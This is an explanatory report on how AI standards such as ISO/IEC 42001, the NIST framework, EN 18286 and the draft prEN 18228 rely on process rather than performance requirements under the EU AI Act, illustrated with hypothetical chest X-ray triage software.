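# Process-Based and Performance-Based Requirements in AI Standards

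## What is the difference between a process requirement and a performance requirement?

Technical standards for artificial intelligence contain two main kinds of requirement. A process requirement obliges the organisation behind an AI system to carry out and document certain activities, such as assessing risks, keeping records and naming the people responsible. The organisation meets it by doing those things, whatever the result. A performance requirement sets a result that the system itself must reach in a test, and lets the organisation choose how to reach it. Most AI standards consist largely of process requirements, so a company can be certified under an AI standard even if nobody outside the company has measured how well its AI works.

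### Standards, certificates and the law

The definition published by HZN, Croatia's national standards body, describes a standard as a document that sets out, for repeated use, "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results". The drafters must reach consensus, and a recognised body must approve the text. The phrase "activities or their results" covers both process and performance requirements. The US government's policy on standards, the Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2016), is equally broad. It lists terminology, dimensions, test methods, performance and management practices as possible contents of a standard. It excludes institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published AI principles would not qualify.

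Expert committees write standards, working under bodies that are mostly non-governmental. The best-known international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Europe has three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, whose members come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. The US policy calls for such committees to be open and balanced, with no single interest in control, and to have an appeals process. It defines consensus as general agreement, which need not be unanimous. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around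 development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Conformity assessment checks whether a product, an organisation or a person meets the requirements of a standard or a law. The provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, can sometimes do the check itself and sign a declaration. In other cases, an outside body tests the product or audits the organisation and issues a certificate. Accreditation checks whether the outside body is competent to do this. The process is the same for products and management systems, so readers learn little from the word "certified" until they know what the clauses require.

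A standard is voluntary unless a buyer writes it into a contract or a law refers to it. US agencies must use voluntary standards in their rules and purchases instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. An agency can incorporate a standard by reference, which makes its text binding without reprinting it in the regulation.

The European Union uses a softer mechanism. The European Commission sends the standards bodies a request listing the legal requirements it wants covered, and the committee drafts the text while Commission officials observe. The Commission then compares the finished text, called a harmonised standard because it was written at the Commission's request, with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that whoever follows the standard meets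 the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a product has to show that it falls short. A provider may still ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way, at its own expense.

For the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas. They include risk management and quality management, which are activities of an organisation, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which are properties of a system. The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on providers' quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026. The Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according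 to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

A provider gains the presumption of conformity by doing whatever the standard requires. Suppose a harmonised standard on accuracy, cited in the Official Journal, required providers only to choose an accuracy measure and record their reasons. A provider that did so would be presumed to meet the accuracy duty, however often its system erred. A committee's choice between process and performance clauses therefore determines much of what the law requires in practice.

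### Where a rule intervenes

Scholars of regulation long saw two choices for rules, which were to tell firms what equipment or methods to use or to tell them what result to achieve. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) added a third option and classified all three by the stage of an organisation's work at which the rule applies.

An organisation plans, acts and produces outputs, and rules can apply to each stage. Management-based rules apply to planning. They require a firm to produce a plan that typically includes an analysis of hazards, measures against them, a procedure for finding and correcting problems, staff training, and a way to evaluate the whole arrangement. Technology-based rules apply to acting and specify the technologies to use or the steps to follow. Performance-based rules apply to outputs and specify what the firm must or must not bring about. "Output"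 here means the effect on society, such as cleaner air or fewer injuries, not the goods a firm sells. Rules about products can be classified the same way. A rule that a car must pass a crash test is performance-based because the test is a proxy for safety, whereas a rule that the car must have a particular feature is technology-based.

In standards, management-based rules correspond to process requirements and technology-based rules to design requirements. An order to clean a cutting blade every two hours concerns a process in the everyday sense, but it is a design requirement because it prescribes a specific step. A process requirement would make the firm work out its own cleaning schedule, write it down and check that it works. According to Coglianese and Lazer, which kind of rule works best depends mainly on how costly the results are to measure and how much firms differ.

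Official policy still uses the older two-way split between design and performance requirements. Under the US circular, agencies should prefer performance standards "where feasible and appropriate", and the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement has a similar rule for what public buyers specify. Both texts favor performance requirements over design requirements. Neither preference has much bearing on process requirements, so citing them against a management standard for AI goes beyond what they cover.

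A fourth kind of clause, the measurement requirement, has no category of its own in the scheme. It requires a provider to measure some property by a set method and declare the result, but sets no minimum. Coglianese and Lazer discuss rules that make firms disclose information, but do not treat them as a separate instrument. When the purpose is to inform the public, they regard disclosure as the goal of the rule, which a regulator can pursue by prescribing the label or by requiring that the public end up informed. When the purpose is to make managers pay attention to their own figures, they count disclosure rules as an elementary form of management-based regulation. A separate category is useful for AI because a measurement requirement produces a number about the system, which a process requirement need not do, yet no system can fail it by scoring badly.

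### One system, four clauses

For example, a hospital might use software to sort chest X-rays. Radiologists normally read the images in order of arrival, but the software moves an image to the front of the queue if it finds signs of something urgent, such as a collapsed lung. A radiologist still reads every image. If the software misses an urgent image, the patient waits in the ordinary queue, perhaps for hours. A false alarm delays everyone whose image was pushed back. The software's sensitivity is the share of urgent images that it flags.

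A standards committee could write any of the following clauses for it. The clauses and their numbers are illustrations, taken from no actual standard.

| Kind of requirement | Sample clause | What an auditor looks at | What a certificate attests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The provider shall list the ways in which the software could miss an urgent X-ray, name a person responsible for each, adopt measures against them and review the list every year. | The list, the records of the reviews, interviews with the people named | The provider runs a risk process of the required form |
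| Design | The software shall outline, on each flagged image, the area that led to the flag. | The software in use and its specification | The product has this feature |
| Performance | On 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, the software shall flag at least 95% of the images that a panel of radiologists judged urgent, and at most 10% of the rest. | The test images, the test records, perhaps a repeat of the test | The tested version reached these values on this test |
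| Measurement | The provider shall run the same test and print both percentages in the instructions for use. | Whether the provider followed the method and printed the figures it obtained | The printed figures are the ones the method gives |

Suppose two providers sell software that flags urgent images. One product flags 97% of them and the other 70%, and both stay within the limit on false alarms. Both providers keep a risk file and publish their figures, and both products outline the suspicious area. Both would get certificates under the process, design and measurement clauses. Only the performance clause would exclude the weaker product, although the measurement clause at least lets a hospital see the difference before it buys.

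A third provider has the opposite problem. Its software flags 96% of urgent images, which passes the performance clause, but the company fails the process clause because it has written nothing down and put nobody in charge of risks. The certificate covers only the version that was tested. If the company ships an update, or a hospital installs a new scanner whose images look slightly different, the software may perform worse, and nobody at the company is responsible for noticing.

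### A difference of degree

Real clauses are less clear-cut than the table. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop at which researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies compared their experience. Participants concluded that pure performance standards and pure design standards are two ends of a spectrum, with most actual rules somewhere between. Many regimes also mix the types. The US railway regulator, for example, requires train cars to meet a performance standard for crashworthiness and prescribes in detail how to inspect them.

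Performance requirements vary in how specific they are. The workshop's example was vegetation beside railway tracks. A loose rule requires that plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, while a tight one requires that they stay at least three feet from the track. The loose rule leaves more to the judgement of both the railway and the inspector. A loose clause for the X-ray software might read "shall reliably flag urgent images". An auditor checking this clause would probably end up reading the provider's own explanation of why its results are good enough, which is close to auditing a process requirement.

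Even the 95% threshold in the table can be read in two ways. If 200 of the 2,000 test images are urgent and the software flags 190 of them, it scores exactly 95%. With so few urgent cases, the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 91% to 97%. The clause has to specify whether the observed score or the lower end of that interval must reach 95%, because this software passes only under the first reading.

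Performance requirements also vary in how directly they measure the harm that prompted the rule. A rule that aircraft passengers must not suffer crash injuries would restate the ultimate aim and leave airlines great freedom in how to meet it. A rule that engines must have enough power to reach cruising altitude quickly serves the same aim less directly and leaves much less freedom. For the X-ray software, the harm is injury or death from late treatment. A clause could limit that harm directly, but the outcome also depends on staffing, the treatment and how ill the patients were, none of which a software company controls. The committee could instead limit the minutes between the scan and the radiologist's reading, which is a less direct measure. Sensitivity on a set of stored images is less direct still. It is easy to test and within the provider's control, but high sensitivity does not help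 a patient who arrives at night when no radiologist is on duty.

A performance requirement set far enough back from the final outcome becomes close to a design requirement. Coglianese and colleagues mention rules that specify the performance of a single pump in an industrial plant, which may leave a firm hardly any choice in how to comply. They also describe the reverse problem at nuclear power stations, where the safety requirement is broad but nobody can observe a meltdown rate directly. Operators have to predict the rate with computer models, and if the regulator dictates the modelling method, they lose much of the freedom the requirement was supposed to give them.

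The boundary between performance and process requirements is also unclear, because a process requirement can oblige a provider to set its own numerical limits and then meet them. Food safety regulation has worked this way for decades. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to adopt HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A firm charts every stage of its production and identifies where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It sets a limit for each of these points, decides how often to check it, and keeps records. When a check shows a breach, the firm must find and remove the cause and keep the affected food off the market. Regulators publish guides with examples, but Coglianese and Lazer stress that the firm chooses its own limits.

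For the X-ray software, such a clause would require the provider to set a minimum sensitivity suited to the intended use, justify it in writing, test every version against it and release none that falls short. The auditor would examine test results as well as files. But one provider might set its minimum at 97% and another at 80%, and the certificate would show only that each had met its own minimum. A hospital would have to ask the provider for that figure to know how sensitive the certified software had to be.

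Process requirements differ in how firmly they bind a firm to its own plan. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to analyse how they use the substances and draw up a plan to reduce them. The firms don't have to carry out the plan, and it stays confidential. The meat rules are much stricter. A processor violates them if its plan lacks a required element, or if it ships contaminated food, however good the plan is. The rule against shipping contaminated food is in substance a performance requirement, though scholars rightly classify the scheme as management-based.

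### Passing a threshold and triggering one

A clause that contains a number is a performance requirement only if the number is a pass threshold, meaning a value that a measured result must meet for the system to conform, like the 95% in the table. A trigger threshold is a value that, once crossed, imposes further duties. Coglianese and colleagues make the same distinction between performance as the content of a legal command and performance as the condition that moves a firm into a different tier of rules.

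Chemical safety law uses a trigger based on quantity rather than performance. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the US Congress ordered new rules for hazardous chemicals. Under the resulting 1992 regulation, a firm that uses more than a specified amount of a listed substance must analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures and have its compliance audited every three years. These duties are process requirements, and the specified amount only determines which firms have them. A firm can exceed that amount without breaking the rule, as long as it then carries out the duties.

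A trigger clause for the X-ray software could read: "If the software misses more than 5% of urgent X-rays in any month, the provider shall investigate the cause and report it to the hospital within 30 days." This is the same threshold as in the table's performance clause, since missing more than 5% means flagging fewer than 95%. Software that flags 93% of urgent images fails the performance clause, but under the trigger clause it can stay in use for years as long as the provider investigates every month that falls short and reports the cause on time.

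The same numerical limit can both trigger an investigation and keep a product out of use. When a meat processor exceeds a limit in its HACCP plan, it must find the cause, and it may not sell any food that the lapse has spoiled. A committee that wanted the same for the X-ray software would have to add a sentence saying whether the hospital may keep using a version that missed too many images while the provider investigates, or must switch it off.

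## What do the main AI standards require, and why did they settle on process?

The best-known general standards for managing AI do not set results that an AI system must reach. These include the international standards ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Europe's EN 18286. Any fixed numbers in them apply to the organisation's own conduct, such as how many days it has to report a death. The organisation chooses any limits on the system's errors.

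### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation sets policy, plans, checks and improves its work. Outside bodies can certify an organisation against it. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it must have on record |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role (developer, user and so on), who has a stake in its AI, and which activities the system covers | The scope of the management system |
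| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The AI policy |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess the effects on people and society, set objectives | The risk process, the treatment plan, the statement of applicability, the objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide money, people, training and document control | Evidence of staff competence |
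| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments at set intervals or after major changes | The results of every assessment |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Decide what to monitor, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Monitoring, audit and review results |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements and deal with their causes | Each failure, the action taken and its result |

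The title of clause 9 is a little misleading, because the clause mainly covers the performance of the management system. The organisation decides what to monitor and how. The maker of the X-ray software might track the share of urgent images the software misses, or how many employees finished their training. An auditor can question a poor choice, but the standard contains no figure to judge it against.

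Annex A adds 38 controls under nine headings, including AI policies, data, and relationships with suppliers and customers. An organisation does not have to adopt them all. It uses its own risk assessment to decide which controls it needs, then checks its list against Annex A for anything it has overlooked. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies every inclusion and exclusion. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls, and a customer cannot see the difference from their certificates alone.

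The control closest to a performance requirement concerns testing. The organisation must define and document how it will verify and validate the system, including the criteria it will use. The X-ray company could set a minimum sensitivity of either 70% or 97%, and the auditor would look for the reasoning behind the figure and proof that the tests took place.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework

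ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, applies ISO's general risk management guidelines, ISO 31000, to AI. It describes a cycle in which an organisation sets the context, identifies and analyses risks, decides which to treat, and monitors and records what happened. Its annexes list typical sources of AI risk and match the steps to the stages of a system's life. The standard contains only guidance, with no requirements that an organisation could fail in an audit.

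ISO 31000 defines risk differently from the EU's AI Act. The standard treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice means the organisation's objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO definition, a collapsed lung that the software misses counts as a risk to the software company only if it affects something the company cares about, such as its liability or its stated aim of keeping patients safe. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, raised this mismatch in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It also pointed out that a document containing only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity.

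NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework has four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divided these into 72 subcategories, each worded as an outcome. Most of the outcomes concern the organisation, so the framework is less performance-based than this wording suggests. For example, one outcome is that the organisation has determined and documented how much risk it tolerates. Under "measure", the organisation picks metrics, tests the system in conditions similar to those of its intended use, and documents the results. Under "manage", it decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. NIST says the framework does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance.

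### EN 18286

EN 18286 has more legal weight than the others because it supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. In October 2025, the joint committee CEN/CLC JTC 21 sent out a full draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), for national comment. The committee may have changed details before the final text, but the draft shows how the standard works.

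The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes customers' expectations. A provider must have a written strategy for complying with the law, a quality policy with measurable objectives, and named people responsible for each process. The provider also needs documented procedures for data, suppliers, system changes, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. For each AI system, it must maintain technical documentation and instructions for use.

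The draft deals more directly with the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A provider must translate its legal duties, including accuracy and robustness, into explicit, unambiguous requirements for each system that can be verified or validated. Its test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges" or other suitable measures for accepting a result. The provider must complete validation before the system goes on the market. Afterwards, it must define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its own objectives, such as a single event, a gradual drift in performance or a value outside a set tolerance. The US meat rules work similarly.

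The fixed numbers that the draft sets for providers' conduct are deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider must report within 2 days if the incident involves critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone died, and 15 days otherwise. A provider that meets these deadlines complies with this clause regardless of how many incidents or deaths it reports.

The legal effect depends on Annex ZA, a table that links the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. A provider gains the presumption of conformity only for the duties in that table. In the draft, the table covers most of Article 17 on quality management, Article 72 on monitoring after release, and the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation. It omits Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions Article 9, on risk management, only in a remark that one entry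 depends on the provider having a risk management system that complies with that article. Separate standards are meant to cover Articles 9 and 15, including the drafts prEN 18228 for risk management and prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness.

CEN-CENELEC's standard EN 18286 changes much less for Article 15 than for quality management. Following it supports a legal presumption that the X-ray company runs a proper quality system, but not that its software finds collapsed lungs.

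### How Europe's first standard arrived

The European Commission first requested standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed the deadline. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) then replaced the first request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

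Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026, three months before the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development that October, according to European Parliament Research. The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves CEN and CENELEC little time under its current terms.

In the meantime, legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice, which cannot give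 a presumption of conformity.

### What the Commission ordered

The committee's focus on process is consistent with the Commission's 2025 request. A recital in the request describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", but the annex, which contains the instructions, calls for "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications of safety and performance requirements. On accuracy, the standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their own metrics and levels. The standards should also set out metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified", which permits sector-specific work on accuracy but does not require a pass threshold.

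EU product law helps explain the recital. Since 1985, EU legislation has set "essential requirements", which are results to attain or hazards to deal with, and left the technical solutions to standards. In this tradition, "performance-based" mostly means that the law does not dictate a technology. The AI Act fits the tradition awkwardly because some of its essential requirements are processes. For example, it requires a working risk management system, so a standard that satisfies the law will contain many process requirements.

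The JRC, the Commission's science service, wanted standards to go beyond a management system and add a focus on systems and products to the organisation-centred view of existing international documents. It said that providers should use tests with suitable metrics and thresholds to show that their risk measures work, and that standards should define the outcomes to achieve as well as the processes. Yet it accepted that a standard may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It saw the main job of a harmonised standard as ensuring that the thresholds providers choose are demonstrably appropriate. The JRC was therefore asking mostly for a stricter process requirement, supported by evidence about the product.

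### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Since 2012, ISO has required new management system standards to follow a template that sets a common sequence of clauses and much of their wording. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has the same main headings as ISO/IEC 27001, the standard on information security. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 took 16 of its 30 definitions of management terms from the template. According to notes in the draft, several clauses are modified from ISO/IEC 42001, and one is identical.

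The template shapes a management standard only after a committee has decided to write one. EN 18286 is a management standard because Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system and the Commission requested a standard for it. It is fairly safe to infer that the template may also help explain why this standard was finished first, since the drafters could adapt existing text.

Official sources also support the explanation that a standard has to serve all sectors, known as horizontal scope. In its request, the Commission concedes that standards cannot always consider each intended purpose, and the JRC made the same point about thresholds. A sensitivity of 95% might be acceptable for sorting X-rays but far too low for detecting pedestrians, and it has no obvious meaning for software that ranks job applicants. This explains why a general standard contains no common pass threshold,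 but not why standards for single uses would lack one.

Immature measurement partly explains why the standards settled on process. NIST's framework lists the lack of agreement on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness among the obstacles to managing AI risk. The JRC noted that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. Official bodies thus saw a measurement problem, but its severity varies by system. Measuring how often X-ray software misses a collapsed lung is easier than measuring whether a general-purpose assistant will give dangerous advice, so the explanation is much stronger for the assistant.

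Consensus voting is a more doubtful explanation. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating national members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A numerical limit creates visible losers, who might gather enough votes to block it, while few would object to a duty to "determine suitable criteria". The JRC found that disagreements over new work items and their scope had strained decision-making and caused delays, but this isn't evidence that members voted down numerical limits. The same international bodies often agree on such limits. IEC's standard for medical electrical equipment, for example, limits the current that may leak into a patient to a small fraction of a milliampere.

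The make-up of the committees is harder to assess because outsiders can see little of it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the EU's ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. In its reply to the ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission described standardisation as "market driven and consensus-based". Seven Commission officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and the Commission said it had no power to interfere with technical content. Its digital department had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to.

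Even a full list of members would not show whether industry steered the choice of process requirements. Large companies have an interest in such requirements, which let them choose their own limits, but a company with the most accurate product would gain from a threshold that its competitors fail. The consumer organisation ANEC also contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). To show that industry steered the choice, a researcher would need minutes, comments on drafts or interviews in which members argued over thresholds.

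It is also conjecture that certifiers shaped the standards to suit their existing business. Companies that already audit ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 can add ISO/IEC 42001 without learning a new format, and annexes to the EN 18286 draft match its clauses with those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The standards therefore suit certifiers, but this doesn't show that certifiers influenced them. Testing laboratories would have the opposite interest, since they would earn money from performance requirements.

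A government agency wrote the NIST framework after public consultation, with no ballot of national standards bodies, no ISO template and no certificates to sell, yet the framework still consists mainly of process. Voting rules, templates and certification therefore cannot be necessary causes of the preference for process, although they may reinforce it in the bodies where they apply.

### The White House Accord

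The White House Accord on Super Intelligence originated even further from the standards bodies. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments signed by six companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

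The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitments of each company |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
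| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

As of 6 December 2026, the commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no binding deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments states a result that a model must reach. The word "minimum" applies to each company's internal standards for its own controls and does not set a pass threshold for models. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should help ensure that models do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways". A company could turn that into a number, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised access attempts in a fixed set of tests, but the published commitments do not require it to.

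The accord weakens the explanations based on committee procedure a little further, since politicians and companies settled on teams, audits and reviews without a committee. But that choice also had its own causes, because the companies had to agree to the terms and few would volunteer for a test that their next model might fail in public.

### Trade law and a possible division of labour

Trade law formally favours performance requirements. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to specify product requirements, wherever appropriate, in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics. Its code of good practice gives standards bodies the same instruction. This is meant to stop countries from writing rules around how their own manufacturers build things. But the agreement, like the US policy on standards, compares performance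 with design rather than with process, so it puts little pressure on committees that write process requirements.

Another part of the code may even favour process requirements for AI. Standards bodies should base their work on existing international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate, and the international standard available for AI management was ISO/IEC 42001. To prevent simple copying, the Commission ruled out international standards that do not fit the purpose and approach of the AI Act, but much of the wording of ISO/IEC 42001 was carried over anyway.

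Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose a layered scheme to avoid the problem of scope, in which horizontal standards would set the methods and sector standards would set the thresholds. For the X-ray software, the horizontal standard might specify how to assemble test images, keep them separate from the training data and report the statistical uncertainty. A committee of radiologists, manufacturers and patient groups would then set the threshold, for example by requiring the software to flag 95% of urgent chest images. Each committee would rule on what it understands, and the sector committees could revise their thresholds without reopening the horizontal standard.

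The Commission's request permits such an arrangement because it allows specifications for particular sectors. However, the more specific accuracy standards in preparation each cover a technology rather than a sector, with one for computer vision and another for language processing. A computer vision standard has to cover both software that analyzes X-rays and software that sorts fruit, so setting thresholds for it is difficult for much the same reason as for a general standard.

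The scheme also depends on a sector committee with the knowledge and authority to choose a number. Medical devices and cars have long had such committees. Software that screens job applicants falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but employers and job seekers have no comparable tradition of agreeing on error rates. A general-purpose model is even harder to assign to a sector, since the same model may draft contracts and answer medical questions.

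## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Where no outside body has set a limit, the provider sets its own. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for accepting risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider has to decide how much harm its system may cause, write that down as a criterion, and hold the system to it.

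The draft supports Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management. The European enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026. The catalogue entry for iTeh's *AI Risk Management* gave 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, a month after the Commission's request expires. DIN, Germany's standards body, took comments on its bilingual version until 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

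The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft of EN 18286 failed at this stage in January 2026, when it fell short of the required majorities and drew 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure under which an AI draft that passes its enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee leaves the comments for the next version. If this measure applies to prEN 18228, a country's comments asking for limits will not affect the first edition unless the draft fails its enquiry.

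### A method from medical devices

The draft is modelled on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The scope of ISO 14971 contains almost the same sentence about acceptable risk levels, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". Both standards define risk as the AI Act does, by the probability and severity of harm. JTC 21 had turned down joint work with ISO and IEC on AI risk management because of the "specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

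Under ISO 31000, by contrast, an organisation decides how much risk to take with its own objectives. That makes sense when the organisation bears the loss, since a company may risk its own money on a new product. The organisation can also share a risk through contracts or insurance. If the maker of the X-ray software insures itself against lawsuits over missed collapsed lungs, the company's risk falls, but patients wait as long as before. The insurance would not count as a control under prEN 18228, because it changes neither the probability nor the severity of harm to patients. The draft's scope excludes "risk faced by organizations".

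### From policy to release

The draft's clauses follow the order below, although a provider repeats the steps throughout the system's life. The right-hand column is an illustration.

| Step | What the provider does | For the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Management decides how the company will set its criteria | Base limits on published figures for delayed diagnoses |
| Criteria | Sets limits for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk | At most a stated number of serious harms per 100,000 images |
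| Analysis | Identifies hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, then estimates each risk | Estimate how often the software misses a collapsed lung and what happens to the patient |
| Evaluation | Compares the estimates with the criteria | Decide whether the risk needs reducing |
| Control | Applies measures in a set order of priority and verifies them | Retrain on more images of small collapses |
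| Residual risk | Evaluates what remains of each risk | Compare the new estimate with the limit |
| Overall residual risk | Evaluates all the remaining risks together | Add the harm from false alarms and outages |
| Monitoring | Collects and reviews information before and after release | Check whether hospitals report more misses than expected |

ISO 14971 prioritizes safe design, then protective measures, then warnings and training as risk controls. A manufacturer should design out a defect if it can, rather than print a warning about it. The evaluation of overall risk matters because small risks add up. Twenty unrelated hazards that each cause 1 serious harm per 100,000 uses together cause 20 per 100,000, even if each is within its own limit.

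Choosing a limit on risk involves a value judgement, even when the choice is informed by objective evidence. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, and it has an annex on using such evidence to establish criteria. Data can show how many patients come to harm when a radiologist reads an urgent image late, but someone still has to judge whether harm to 1 such patient in 10,000 is tolerable. An auditor can then check where the limit came from and whether the system meets it.

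### Two providers and one clause

Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 chest X-rays are urgent and the software misses 3% of those, or 30 images. If the delay seriously harms one in ten of the affected patients, the residual risk is 3 serious harms per 100,000 uses.

Two providers have developed software with this same estimated risk. Provider A accepts up to 10 serious harms per 100,000 uses and may release its product. Provider B accepts up to 1 per 100,000 and may not. Both conform to the same clause if they can justify their criteria, because each set a limit, estimated the risk and acted on the comparison. On the same assumptions, A could release software that caught only 90% of urgent images, while B's would have to catch 99%. In a country that takes 10 million chest X-rays a year, A's limit would allow 1,000 serious harms a year and B's would allow 100.

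The estimate is also less reliable than it looks, because a test on stored images can measure the 3% but not the one-in-ten figure, which depends partly on the hospital and the patients. The risk would rise to A's limit if one missed patient in three came to serious harm, and fall to B's if one in thirty did. B could therefore get its product to market by revising that one assumption, and an auditor would need clinical data to dispute the change.

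An auditor has one way to challenge A's criterion. Under the draft, providers are to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", defined as accepted good practice rather than the latest research. A's limit looks hard to defend on this test if competing products cause a tenth of the harm, but the test supports the limit if every provider on the market uses it.

### What Article 9 adds

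Article 9 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment.

The article does limit the provider's freedom. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, mitigate those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Before release, it must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the intended purpose and were defined in advance. A provider may not, for example, set a pass mark of 92% sensitivity after seeing its system score 93%.

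The Act does not say what the thresholds should be. The system must meet them, but each provider can have its own. The draft standard also contains a process for updating acceptability criteria, so Provider B may be able to raise its limit to 1 per 10,000, document its reasons and evaluate the software again.

If a market surveillance authority finds that a high-risk system endangers people even though it complies with the Act, Article 82 obliges the authority to require corrective measures. This is a real check on Provider A, but it works case by case and usually after release. If the Commission cites prEN 18228 in the Official Journal, A will also start with a presumption of conformity.

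### "As far as possible" or as far as reasonable

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had stricter wording. It required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this phrase to medical device law. In 2010 the Commission objected to ISO 14971 because it let manufacturers weigh costs when deciding whether to reduce a risk further. ISO then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible, regardless of cost. The bodies that certify devices reported that this left them unsure when a manufacturer had reduced a risk enough, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost analysis in a separate document.

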